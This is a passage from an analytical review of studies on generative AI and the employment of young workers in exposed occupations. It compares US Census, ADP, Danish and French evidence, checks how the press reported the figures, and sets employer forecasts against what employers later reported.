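The strongest support in government data for the Stanford result comes from Tucker's Census Bureau working paper, which uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Tucker divides employment into cells, each covering one industry in one state, such as software publishing in Texas. The paper then ranks these cells by AI exposure and follows workers aged 22 to 24 before and after ChatGPT's release.

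In the most exposed fifth of cells, the number of young people hired fell immediately after the release and stayed lower. Over the next ten quarters, to mid-2025, young workers' employment in these cells fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because of the fall in hiring, as in the ADP records. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in less exposed ones.

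Tucker found that higher exposure went with lower employment and fewer hires of young workers within most sectors. That counts against the possibility that the result comes from a slump in the few sectors that make up most of the top fifth by exposure. The American Community Survey, however, shows a clear gap only in professional, information and financial services.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but mainly because it is hires divided by the number of young workers employed, and that number had fallen. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people, loses 40% of them each year and hires 40 to replace them. If it cuts hiring to 30 a year, its hiring rate drops from 40% to 30%. Employment then shrinks until it levels off at 75, where 30 hires a year are again 40% of the workforce, even though the industry hires ten fewer young people each year than before.

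Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries. This method, a triple difference, removes anything that affects both age groups equally. In an invented example, employment changes as follows:

| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | −12% | −2% | −10 points |
| Older workers | −3% | −1% | −2 points |

The triple difference is −8 points, the part of the young workers' decline that older workers did not share.

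Tucker's triple-difference estimates give some evidence that employment, hiring and separations had already begun to change around the start of the pandemic. The paper discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. However, job gains among young workers and the hiring of young people to replace employees who had left both dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, relative to the same measures for older workers in the same industries.

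These records help address the concern that jobs moved to firms outside the ADP sample. If entry-level jobs had only moved from large software companies to small ones in the same state, the total for that industry and state would not have fallen. Tucker found that such totals did fall in the most exposed industries. Jobs could still have moved to other industries, for example if hospitals hired the programmers that software companies no longer wanted.

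A more serious limitation is that the records don't include workers' occupations. A receptionist at a software company counts as working in an exposed industry, while a programmer at a hospital may not. The records therefore can't show whether the missing young workers would have done work that AI can do. For the same reason, Tucker's 12% does not replicate the Stanford study's 13%, although both figures are in the same direction.

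### Official wage statistics

The government's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics break down employment by occupation but not by age. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) used them to compare occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI exposure, and found no statistically detectable difference in how employment changed. This is compatible with the ADP records, in which the gap is small for workers of all ages combined.

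Their results for pay are harder to reconcile with ADP's. High exposure was associated with a 4.9% decline in wages relative to low exposure in the official statistics, and with a 10.8% decline in starting wages in data from Revelio Labs. The ADP records show hardly any relationship between exposure and base pay, and no obvious one for young people's starting pay. Employers may therefore have adjusted wages more than the Stanford study's sixth fact suggests.

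### Unemployment among graduates in summer 2026

The most recent study to find little effect is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). It uses Current Population Survey data up to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many people start looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

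Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates in 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who has not looked for work in the past four weeks, so they also calculated a rate that includes the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but aren't searching. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Comparing occupations, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

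These results count against the prediction that AI would cause a sudden jump in graduate unemployment in 2026, but they are less informative about a gradual change. If AI had been making it harder to find work since 2024, two of the four comparison summers would already include part of its effect. The comparison with young people without degrees would also miss any harm that AI did to both groups, for example by reducing customer service jobs.

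### Unemployment by AI exposure

In *AI and Jobs*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) compared unemployment between occupations. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, they found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI, and the broad conclusion held for several measures of exposure.

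*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), extends their figures to 2026. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR takes this as a sign of a generally weaker labour market rather than of job losses from AI. It still thinks AI may be partly to blame for new graduates' difficulties, and cites the ADP results as evidence.

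Unemployment rates by occupation are a poor test of whether AI is closing off entry-level jobs, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation. A graduate who worked in a warehouse as a student and now can't find a job as an analyst is counted as an unemployed warehouse worker. If AI had eliminated the analyst job, the measured unemployment rate would have risen among warehouse workers, who are in the group least exposed to AI.

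### The Yale Budget Lab

The Budget Lab at Yale University examines the whole workforce. Its first report, in October 2025, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' Brookings article, explains that if AI had automated work on a large scale, fewer people should have been working in the jobs most at risk, but they found a broadly stable labour market.

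The lab's update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same conclusion. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also didn't clearly follow the arrival of AI.

This agrees with the Stanford study's first fact, that there has been no widespread job loss. It doesn't contradict the second, which is about young workers in exposed jobs, because that group is too small to have much effect on figures for the whole workforce.

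### Young people with and without degrees

The Economic Innovation Group has also questioned whether graduates are the right people to study. Two of its economists, Ozimek and Goldschlag, argue that graduates' rising unemployment rate is misleading. Over the year before their analysis, young people without degrees were more likely than graduates to give up looking for work and so drop out of the unemployment figures. The share of young graduates who had a job or were looking for one was about the same as in mid-2023.

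The employed share of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell in both groups described earlier, and it lagged behind that of other workers at every level of education. Ozimek and Goldschlag conclude that the weak job market for young people in general is what needs explaining. AI replacing graduates is therefore an incomplete explanation at best. Ozimek and Goldschlag's analysis compared people by education, not occupation, so it doesn't show that exposed and less exposed occupations did equally well.

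AI could also hurt young people without taking over any of their tasks. In *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, the Economic Innovation Group suggests that uncertainty, including about AI, may be making employers reluctant to hire. A company that doesn't know how many people it will need in two years might postpone hiring for all kinds of jobs. Comparisons between more and less exposed occupations would miss most of this effect, because hiring would fall in both.

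### Why fewer exposed jobs need not mean more unemployment

A count of jobs in an occupation and an unemployment rate measure different things. When a company decides not to hire a graduate, the occupation has one worker fewer, but the graduate may find other work. Take 100 young people who want to work, in an invented town in two different years:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 57 | 51 |
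| In less exposed jobs | 37 | 42 |
| Unemployed | 6 | 7 |

Employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11%, while employment in the others grew by 14%. That left exposed employment 21% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, a slightly larger shortfall than in the ADP records. Yet unemployment rose by only one percentage point, so a study could correctly find a large decline in exposed jobs even if another correctly found almost no change in unemployment.

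A survey could easily miss such a small rise. If it reached 1,000 of these young people in each year, the margin of error for the change in their unemployment rate would be about two percentage points. The researchers would report no significant increase even though unemployment had gone up.

The harm to young people would also be smaller than the shortfall suggests, but not zero. Some of the five extra people in less exposed jobs may be graduates earning less than they expected, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

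This reasoning reconciles the ADP records with most of the studies that find little, but not with the American Community Survey. Both sources count 22- to 25-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations, and their results still differ by about nine points without the survey's weights. Survey data for later years would be a better test because they cover the period when the ADP gap was widest. If the Census Bureau keeps its new method for estimating the population, comparisons that start in 2024 should also avoid most of the weighting problem.

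## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer young workers?

Firms that adopt AI appear to hire fewer young workers in the United States, but not in Denmark. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment at American firms that adopted generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found almost no difference between Danish workplaces that encourage staff to use AI chatbots and those that don't. The two studies define adoption very differently, so both could be right.

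### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Exposure scores don't show which firms use AI. If using AI reduces the need for young accountants, a firm that has automated its bookkeeping should have cut their hiring more than a firm that forbids chatbots. If both cut back equally, something other than their own use of AI is probably responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run this test because ADP's firms are anonymous, but they call it a promising way to measure AI's effect.

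They also warn that companies decide for themselves whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. For example, a software company that hired too many people in 2021 might be both keen to try AI and under pressure to save money. They add that adoption is hard to observe, since a company can pay for licences that nobody uses, and employees can use a free chatbot without telling anyone.

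Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI, and one firm's use of AI can affect its rivals. Take two invented advertising agencies that would each employ 20 juniors if AI did not exist. Only the first uses AI:

| What happens | Juniors at the AI user | Juniors at the rival | Apparent effect of adoption | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces juniors at the agency that uses it | 18 | 20 | −10% | −2 |
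| Both agencies hire less because they expect AI to replace juniors | 18 | 18 | 0% | −4 |
| The AI user wins clients from its rival | 21 | 15 | +40% | −4 |

Comparing the agencies gives the right answer only in the first row. In the second, the comparison shows no effect, although the prospect of AI eliminated four jobs. In the third, AI seems to be good for juniors. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The comparison shows how adopters fared relative to other firms, but not how AI affected both groups.

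### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger used almost 200 million job postings and the résumés of about 65 million workers, all from Revelio Labs, which also supplied the data for Lambert and Schindler's study of remote work. The records cover more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. As in that study, "junior" refers to Revelio's seniority levels, not age.

The researchers counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had posted at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the company's work or run it there. They searched for postings by keyword, then had a language model check that each one was for such a role. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had qualified, or 3.7% of the sample. These firms accounted for about 16% of employment, so they were on average about five times as large as the others.

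The study then compares the change in junior employment at adopters with the change at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. The two groups moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022, and then adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also made three narrower comparisons:

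| Comparison | Change in junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters with other firms | −9% after six quarters |
| The same, measured against senior staff at each firm | −9% after six quarters |
| More exposed with less exposed occupations, at adopters relative to other firms | −7% from late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Before and after a firm's first integrator posting, relative to other firms | −8% after eight quarters |

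The second comparison includes firm-time effects, as the Stanford study's original 13% estimate did. In the third, the decline was steepest in the occupations where AI could do most of the work. The fourth tracks junior employment before and after a firm's first integrator job posting, whereas the first treats the firm as an adopter from the start, even if that posting came in 2024. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the posting, and there was no significant difference from other firms in the eight quarters before it.

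After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in job postings for junior roles at firms that adopted AI, but not for senior roles. Juniors do not seem to have taken on senior tasks in their place.

Still, both this decline, which began in early 2023, and the first losses in the ADP records came surprisingly early. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling junior posts because they expected AI to take over the work. As in the ADP records, most of the decline came from reduced hiring. That fits their explanation, because not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test the explanation directly, and they add that the decline may prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

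They also checked whether adopters' junior staff are unusually sensitive to interest rates and found no evidence of it. Allowing for separate trends among juniors and seniors in each industry did not change the result. Remote work may still account for part of the decline. When Lambert and Schindler tested both remote work and AI exposure in Revelio's data, remote work explained most of the apparent effect of AI exposure.

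Even if AI caused the whole 9% decline, these firms employ too few juniors to explain much of the gap in the ADP records. If they employ 16% of juniors, a 9% decline lowers total junior employment by about 1.4%. In the ADP records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is about 11% lower than it would have been if exposed occupations had kept pace. The comparison is rough because the two sources define young workers differently, but most of the ADP gap would have to come from firms that use AI without recruiting integrators, firms that hire less because they expect AI to improve, or causes other than AI.

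### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard, whose paper first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, asked workers about AI instead of inferring its use from job postings. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. These records cover everyone who worked at a workplace, including those who didn't answer the survey or had left.

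About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% only allowed it and 6% prohibited it. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged it with others employing people in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. None of the differences they looked for appeared, and their estimates leave little room for one:

| Outcome at workplaces that encourage chatbots | Largest effect the estimates allow |
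|---|---|
| Total hours worked | 2% |
| Young workers' share of employment | One-third of a percentage point |
| Monthly rates of job creation and destruction | 0.5% of employment |

The result was the same at workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training.

These limits are narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as the American one. Young workers made up about 8% of employment in the Danish data. If their number fell by 9% and the number of other workers didn't change, their share would drop to about 7.3%, twice the fall that the Danish estimates allow. The comparison is approximate because the American study defines juniors by position rather than age.

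Denmark has nevertheless had a decline like the one in the ADP records. Employment of young workers fell in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, and their share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had had the largest fall their estimates allow, these workplaces would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline.

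The Danish finding is the best evidence so far that something other than companies' own use of AI reduced young people's employment. Selection bias is also less of a concern than in the American study, because Danish workplaces that adopted AI look much like those that didn't. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether workplaces encourage chatbot use.

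But workers in the comparison group use AI too. Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing else, the figures were 76% and 18%. The study therefore compares workplaces that use AI more with workplaces that use it less, which makes any effect harder to find.

Comparing adopters with other firms could also miss a hiring freeze across all firms, as with the two advertising agencies that both cut back. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on rivals must be small, because an adopter can affect other firms' employment only if its own employment changes, and adopters' employment didn't change. This holds if adopters take business from their rivals, but not if companies hire less because of what they expect AI to do. They also mention such freezes, along with the state of the economy, as possible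 reasons for the decline in young workers' employment.

They think employers have so far responded to AI by reorganizing work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers had taken some initiative, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. If adoption is still at an early stage, it could reduce hiring later.

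### Other evidence from Europe and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, that employers in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since late 2022, with the largest falls in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have also declined. Firms that report using AI intensively have not clearly diverged from other firms in their total number of employees.

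The French press reported some of the figures. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, employers make 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among 21- to 29-year-olds. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hires in office occupations at 28% and noted that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. France therefore has the same overlap between remote work and AI exposure as the United States.

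A 28% fall in hires can reduce the number of young people with jobs by less than 28%, especially when fewer of them are leaving their jobs. Permanent contracts are also only part of the French entry-level job market, so some people whom firms would previously have hired permanently may have found fixed-term work.

The French result for firms that use AI heavily is weak evidence about young workers. If a tenth of a company's staff are young, losing 9% of them shrinks its total staff by less than 1%. To test whether AI use reduced the hiring of young people, the researchers would need to compare young hires at these firms with those at other firms.

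In Sweden, hiring also fell more than departures rose. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes a large decline in hires of 22- to 25-year-olds at employers with high AI exposure, and a change in departures only about a quarter as large. The article links the reliance on reduced hiring to Sweden's limits on dismissals, which include a general requirement to dismiss the newest staff first. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because the ADP records show a similar pattern in the US, where the rules don't apply. The Swedish study also ranks employers by exposure, so it doesn't show which of them use AI.

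Hosseini and Lichtinger include Klein Teeselink's work on the United Kingdom among the studies that link AI adoption or exposure to falling junior employment. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia reported widespread AI use but little effect on employment. However, managers might not notice a small drop in junior hiring, or might attribute it to something else.

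The Canadian evidence is tentative and concerns occupations, not firms. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* finds few signs of a large effect, but some indications that certain people now have more trouble finding work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### States that use Claude the most

The Stanford study comes closest to testing the effect of adoption when it compares US states. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the group of states that use Claude most.

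This 19% is the fall in the number of workers in the heavy-use states, and it is comparable to the 12% fall in the most exposed quintile across all states. The study's headline figure is also 19%, by coincidence, but it measures how far employment fell short of where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. If less exposed jobs in the heavy-use states grew by 10%, as they did nationally, the shortfall there would be about 26% (0.81 ÷ 1.10 = 0.74).

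State data are a crude substitute for firm data. A state's consultants might use Claude heavily while its banks, which barely use it, stop hiring graduates. The data on Claude use also come from a February 2026 release, after much of the decline had happened. Differences between the states' industries could also be an explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies of firms differ in almost every respect:

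| Study | Country | What counts as adoption | What the study compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States | Recruiting someone to introduce or run generative AI | Number of junior employees | −9% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | Young workers' share of employment | No detectable effect |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France | Reporting intensive AI use | Total employment | No clear difference |

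The French study measured a different outcome, which is enough to explain its result, since total employment is a poor guide to what happens to a small group. That can't explain the Danish result, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked specifically at young workers, with enough precision to detect a 9% decline.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in both the United States and Denmark, but the results differ on whether the decline is larger at firms that adopted AI. Differences between the countries don't explain this well. Danish workers use generative AI about as much as Americans do, and Danish firms can hire and dismiss people at similarly low cost.

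The difference in period also explains little of this disagreement, because the American decline had already reached 9% by mid-2024 and the Danish data run until the end of that year. But both studies are limited as evidence about the present, because neither follows employment through the second half of 2025 or into 2026. Over that time, AI models have improved greatly and the ADP gap has continued to widen.

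The results most likely differ because the studies measure adoption differently. The American study counts 3.7% of firms as adopters, and the Danish one counts 43% of workplaces. An employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot may only be making existing jobs easier, while one that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations may be redesigning the work that juniors used to do. In a survey by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France in early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI. A few months later, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), still described adoption as modest.

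Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings are a good measure of who uses chatbots. Hosseini and Lichtinger agree that postings miss "silent" adoption, when employees use AI without a formal programme. They argue that this should make their estimate too small, because some firms in the comparison group are really adopters. That is true if silent adoption also reduces junior hiring, but Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results suggest it may not.

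Spending could be a better measure of AI adoption because it shows how much a firm invests in AI, not just whether it uses any. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) take this approach in a working paper for the Ramp Economics Lab, part of a company that handles business expenses. But spending records miss free tools, and they don't show whether AI is replacing junior work or helping juniors do it.

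One Danish result suggests that the different measures of adoption don't fully explain why the Danish and American findings differ. Young workers' employment did not change even at workplaces that had invested in a company chatbot and training as well as encouraging chatbot use. The American adopters may therefore have cut junior jobs partly for reasons unrelated to AI, despite the authors' checks. Applying both measures to the same firms would help settle this. If Danish companies that recruit AI integrators also employed fewer young people than similar companies that only encourage chatbot use, the kind of adoption would be the best explanation. Otherwise, the American result would seem more likely to reflect differences between the firms themselves.

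## How did the press, economists, employers and graduates respond?

Most news reports in August 2025 presented AI as the cause of the decline, which the study had not shown. Coverage of the revised paper a year later was more divided. Some outlets opened with the absence of mass job losses, and others with the 19% gap. Employers predicted far more AI job cuts than they later reported, and young people became more worried about AI and work.

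### Headlines and figures

Several outlets blamed AI in their headlines on the day the study came out. Axios and the business magazine Entrepreneur presented AI's effect as fact in *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* (Axios, 2025) and *These Fields Are Losing the Most Entry-Level Jobs to AI* (Shibu, 2025). A Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *AI makes it harder for entry-level coders to find jobs, study says* (Metz, 2025), attributed the claim to the researchers, who had only called their results consistent with an effect of AI.

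In August 2026 the headlines conflicted. GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), a summary of a Warp News article, left out the 19% gap. The Polish magazine iMagazine's *Zwijanie drabiny* (2026) ("Rolling up the ladder") led with the 19% and blamed AI for quietly cutting young people off from the labour market.

Many of the figures in these articles don't match the paper either:

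| Article | Figure in the article | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, August 2025 | Employment of young workers in AI-affected jobs fell 16% | A 13% relative decline |
| Metz, August 2025 | Employment of beginners in the most exposed fields fell 13% | A 13% relative decline; the actual fall was 6% in the two most exposed quintiles |
| Shibu, August 2025 | Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell 13% | Their total employment was stagnant |
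| iMagazine, August 2026 | Employment of young people in AI-affected jobs fell 19% | The actual fall was 11%; the 19% is a shortfall against less exposed jobs |
| GPA, August 2026 | US employment grew about 6% | Employment grew 6% in the ADP sample and 3% nationally |

GPA's headline is about unemployment, which payroll records can't measure. Axios's 16% is puzzling because the paper's headline figure did not become 16% until November 2025.

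Some outlets reported the study more accurately. In Fortune, *First-of-its-kind Stanford study* (Lichtenberg, 2025) kept the word "relative" and gave the 6% fall separately. But it also reported that the study had ruled out interest rates and the pandemic as explanations. The study had not ruled them out, as its authors' February 2026 note made clear.

In *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* ("Young people's predicament is more than 'harder to find a job'"), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026) first noted that there was no mass unemployment, then reported the 19% figure and warned that it did not mean 19% of young people had lost their jobs to AI. The article compared the 19% with the July 2025 figure of 15%, which uses the same measure, rather than with the 13%, which does not. Its one error was describing the gap as a departure from historical trends, because the calculation uses only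 growth since November 2022.

Mousicos mistakenly claimed that companies hire less if they see AI as a replacement for people. Axios attributed the same claim to Brynjolfsson that day, so the error may have started with an interview.

Old figures also reached students. In May 2026 the careers office at Amherst College posted a summary, Loeb Center's *AI is having 'a significant and disproportionate' effect* (2026). It reported a 13% drop in employment "between 2022 and 2026", but the data behind that figure end in July 2025.

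### What the authors said in public

Brynjolfsson was more willing to blame AI in interviews than in the paper. In August 2025 he told Axios that there was "definitely evidence that AI is beginning to have a big effect". He added that nobody could know for sure, but "it does look like AI is behind these big changes".

By June 2026 Brynjolfsson was more cautious about the cause of the decline but more certain that it would last. A second Fortune article, *'It's not going away'*, took its headline from his remark "Whatever it is, it's not going away" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg went further, writing that Brynjolfsson had tested the finding against every major counter-argument and that the pattern had held each time. The tests in the article covered interest rates, the technology industry and remote work, but not education. In the revised paper two months later, controlling for education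 shrank the gap more than any other control did.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, the summary that accompanied the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that they did not know whether the patterns would "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse". They added that they did not regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive evidence.

In a June 2026 blog post that Lichtenberg quotes, ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, called AI's overall effect on jobs "modest" but saw "dramatic differences" between career stages.

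### Economists who doubt a jobs crisis

Many sceptics are arguing against claims of mass unemployment, which the Stanford study doesn't make. In May 2026, on the podcast episode *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, the economist Alex Imas discussed the gap between talk of AI job losses and the facts (Thompson, 2026). One of the episode's points is that employment in software engineering is still growing. That is compatible with the ADP records, which show employment rising among older developers and falling among the youngest.

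The columnist Ezra Klein also found economists doubtful that mass joblessness was coming, but the public was more worried. Klein (2026), in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, cites a March Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Thirty per cent were worried about their own jobs.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is probably the best-known sceptic, but the public dispute between Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson is mainly about how much AI will raise productivity. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu called much of the discussion of that "brainless", meaning speculative. Acemoglu does accept that the technology has improved, and described "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026, with AI agents getting much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks, in a Washington Post interview quoted by MIT News.

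Some economists challenged the study more directly. They accept that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, but doubt that AI is the main reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet at Google, for example, blame interest rates.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited his warning about entry-level jobs in the introduction to the November 2025 version of their paper, as an example of the concerns they wanted to test against data.

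Nothing on that scale has happened so far. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In the ADP records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 11% since November 2022, and AI may not have caused all of the decline.

In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported, citing the Stanford lab's dashboard, that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Five years at that rate would remove about 18% of the jobs (0.962⁵ ≈ 0.82). To lose half of them in five years, employment would have to shrink by 13% a year, more than three times as fast. AI models are improving quickly, so the pace could change, and the five years don't end until May 2030.

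Amodei's position has moved back and forth. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay, but argued more hopefully in May that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. In June, Amodei again suggested that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reported that month that Microsoft's AI chief had also retreated from earlier comments about automating white-collar work.

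In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among others, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Fortune presented this in a headline as proof that Amodei was wrong, but McCrory had measured unemployment only up to 2026, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor guide to entry-level hiring.

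Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu quote him, but their data for that summer show no such spike.

### What employers predict and what they do

Companies have been poor at predicting how AI will change their staffing. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected one in the following year. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will report one.

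The survey asked about total headcount, so it could miss a change in who gets hired. A company that filled three junior vacancies with experienced people would report no reduction.

Recruiters of business graduates have made the opposite mistake and hired fewer people than they planned. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey by the Graduate Management Admission Council in which 74% of employers had expected to hire graduates with a master's degree in finance, but only 68% did. The same employers' estimates of median starting salaries fell between 2025 and 2026:

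| New hires | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bachelor's degree | $75,000 | $72,000 | −4.0% |
| With an MBA | $125,000 | $120,000 | −4.0% |
| Experienced, from industry | $110,000 | $107,500 | −2.3% |

Pay fell slightly more for graduates than for experienced people, which would be consistent with AI affecting beginners. But pay fell for all three groups, so a generally weak market for business staff could also explain the drop.

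British employers sound more optimistic. In Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI*, 53% of employers expected entry-level hiring to stay at similar levels over the next three years, and 27% expected it to increase. None expected large-scale job losses from AI. They said market conditions, reorganization and tight budgets influenced entry-level hiring more than AI did. These are also only plans, and the American surveys show that what employers do can differ greatly from what they plan.

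### Layoffs that companies link to AI

Some layoffs linked to AI happened because employees weren't using it, rather than because it had taken over their work. The software company IgniteTech dismissed nearly 80% of its staff in 2023. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune that employees had been too slow to start using AI and that the aim was not a smaller workforce, Lichtenberg reported. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, admitted firing engineers for a similar reason, according to Mousicos.

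Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced layoffs of 17% of its workforce while increasing its focus on AI, as Konduparty reported in the American Bazaar. Such a company might be replacing people with AI or cutting other departments to pay for AI development. None of the three cases shows what happened to junior hiring.

Surveys of people who have lost a job give very different estimates of AI's role. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) covers 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year. An anonymous blog post, SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), cites two more recent surveys, by Gallup and the job-search company ResumeGenius:

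| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | AI or automation was the main reason | 1% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | AI or automation played a role | 13% |
| ResumeGenius, July 2026 | Their employer confirmed that AI or automation contributed | 22% |
| ResumeGenius, July 2026 | They believed AI or automation contributed | 53% |

The questions explain part of the difference, because AI can contribute to a layoff without being the main reason for it. The samples also differ. ResumeGenius used a commercial panel that people choose to join, and the Verasight sample is so small that its margin of error is ten percentage points.

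### Dixon's survey of workers

In the summer of 2026 Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans how AI had affected their careers since 2023. Dixon reports in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI.

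The YouGov survey cannot detect jobs that employers never offered. Suppose an accounting firm used to hire ten graduates a year and, because of AI, now hires six. Of the other four, three find work in shops and one is unemployed. The survey covers only people in work, so YouGov could interview only nine of the ten. All nine would correctly say that they had not lost a job to AI, and the result would be 0%, although AI had eliminated four openings.

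Dixon's result therefore doesn't contradict the Stanford study, which attributes the decline mainly to reduced hiring.

The 3% is uncertain even as a measure of layoffs. It leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another. Dixon also points out that workers can't easily know whether AI was the cause. With 1,250 respondents, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Another 3% to 4% of respondents were unsure.

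SmarterArticles calculates that three per cent would be about 4.9 million people nationwide, more than 40 times the number of job cuts that US employers publicly attributed to AI in the first nine months of 2026. Dixon's question covers a longer period, but that can't explain most of the difference. Either many workers blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, or employers rarely mention AI when it is the cause.

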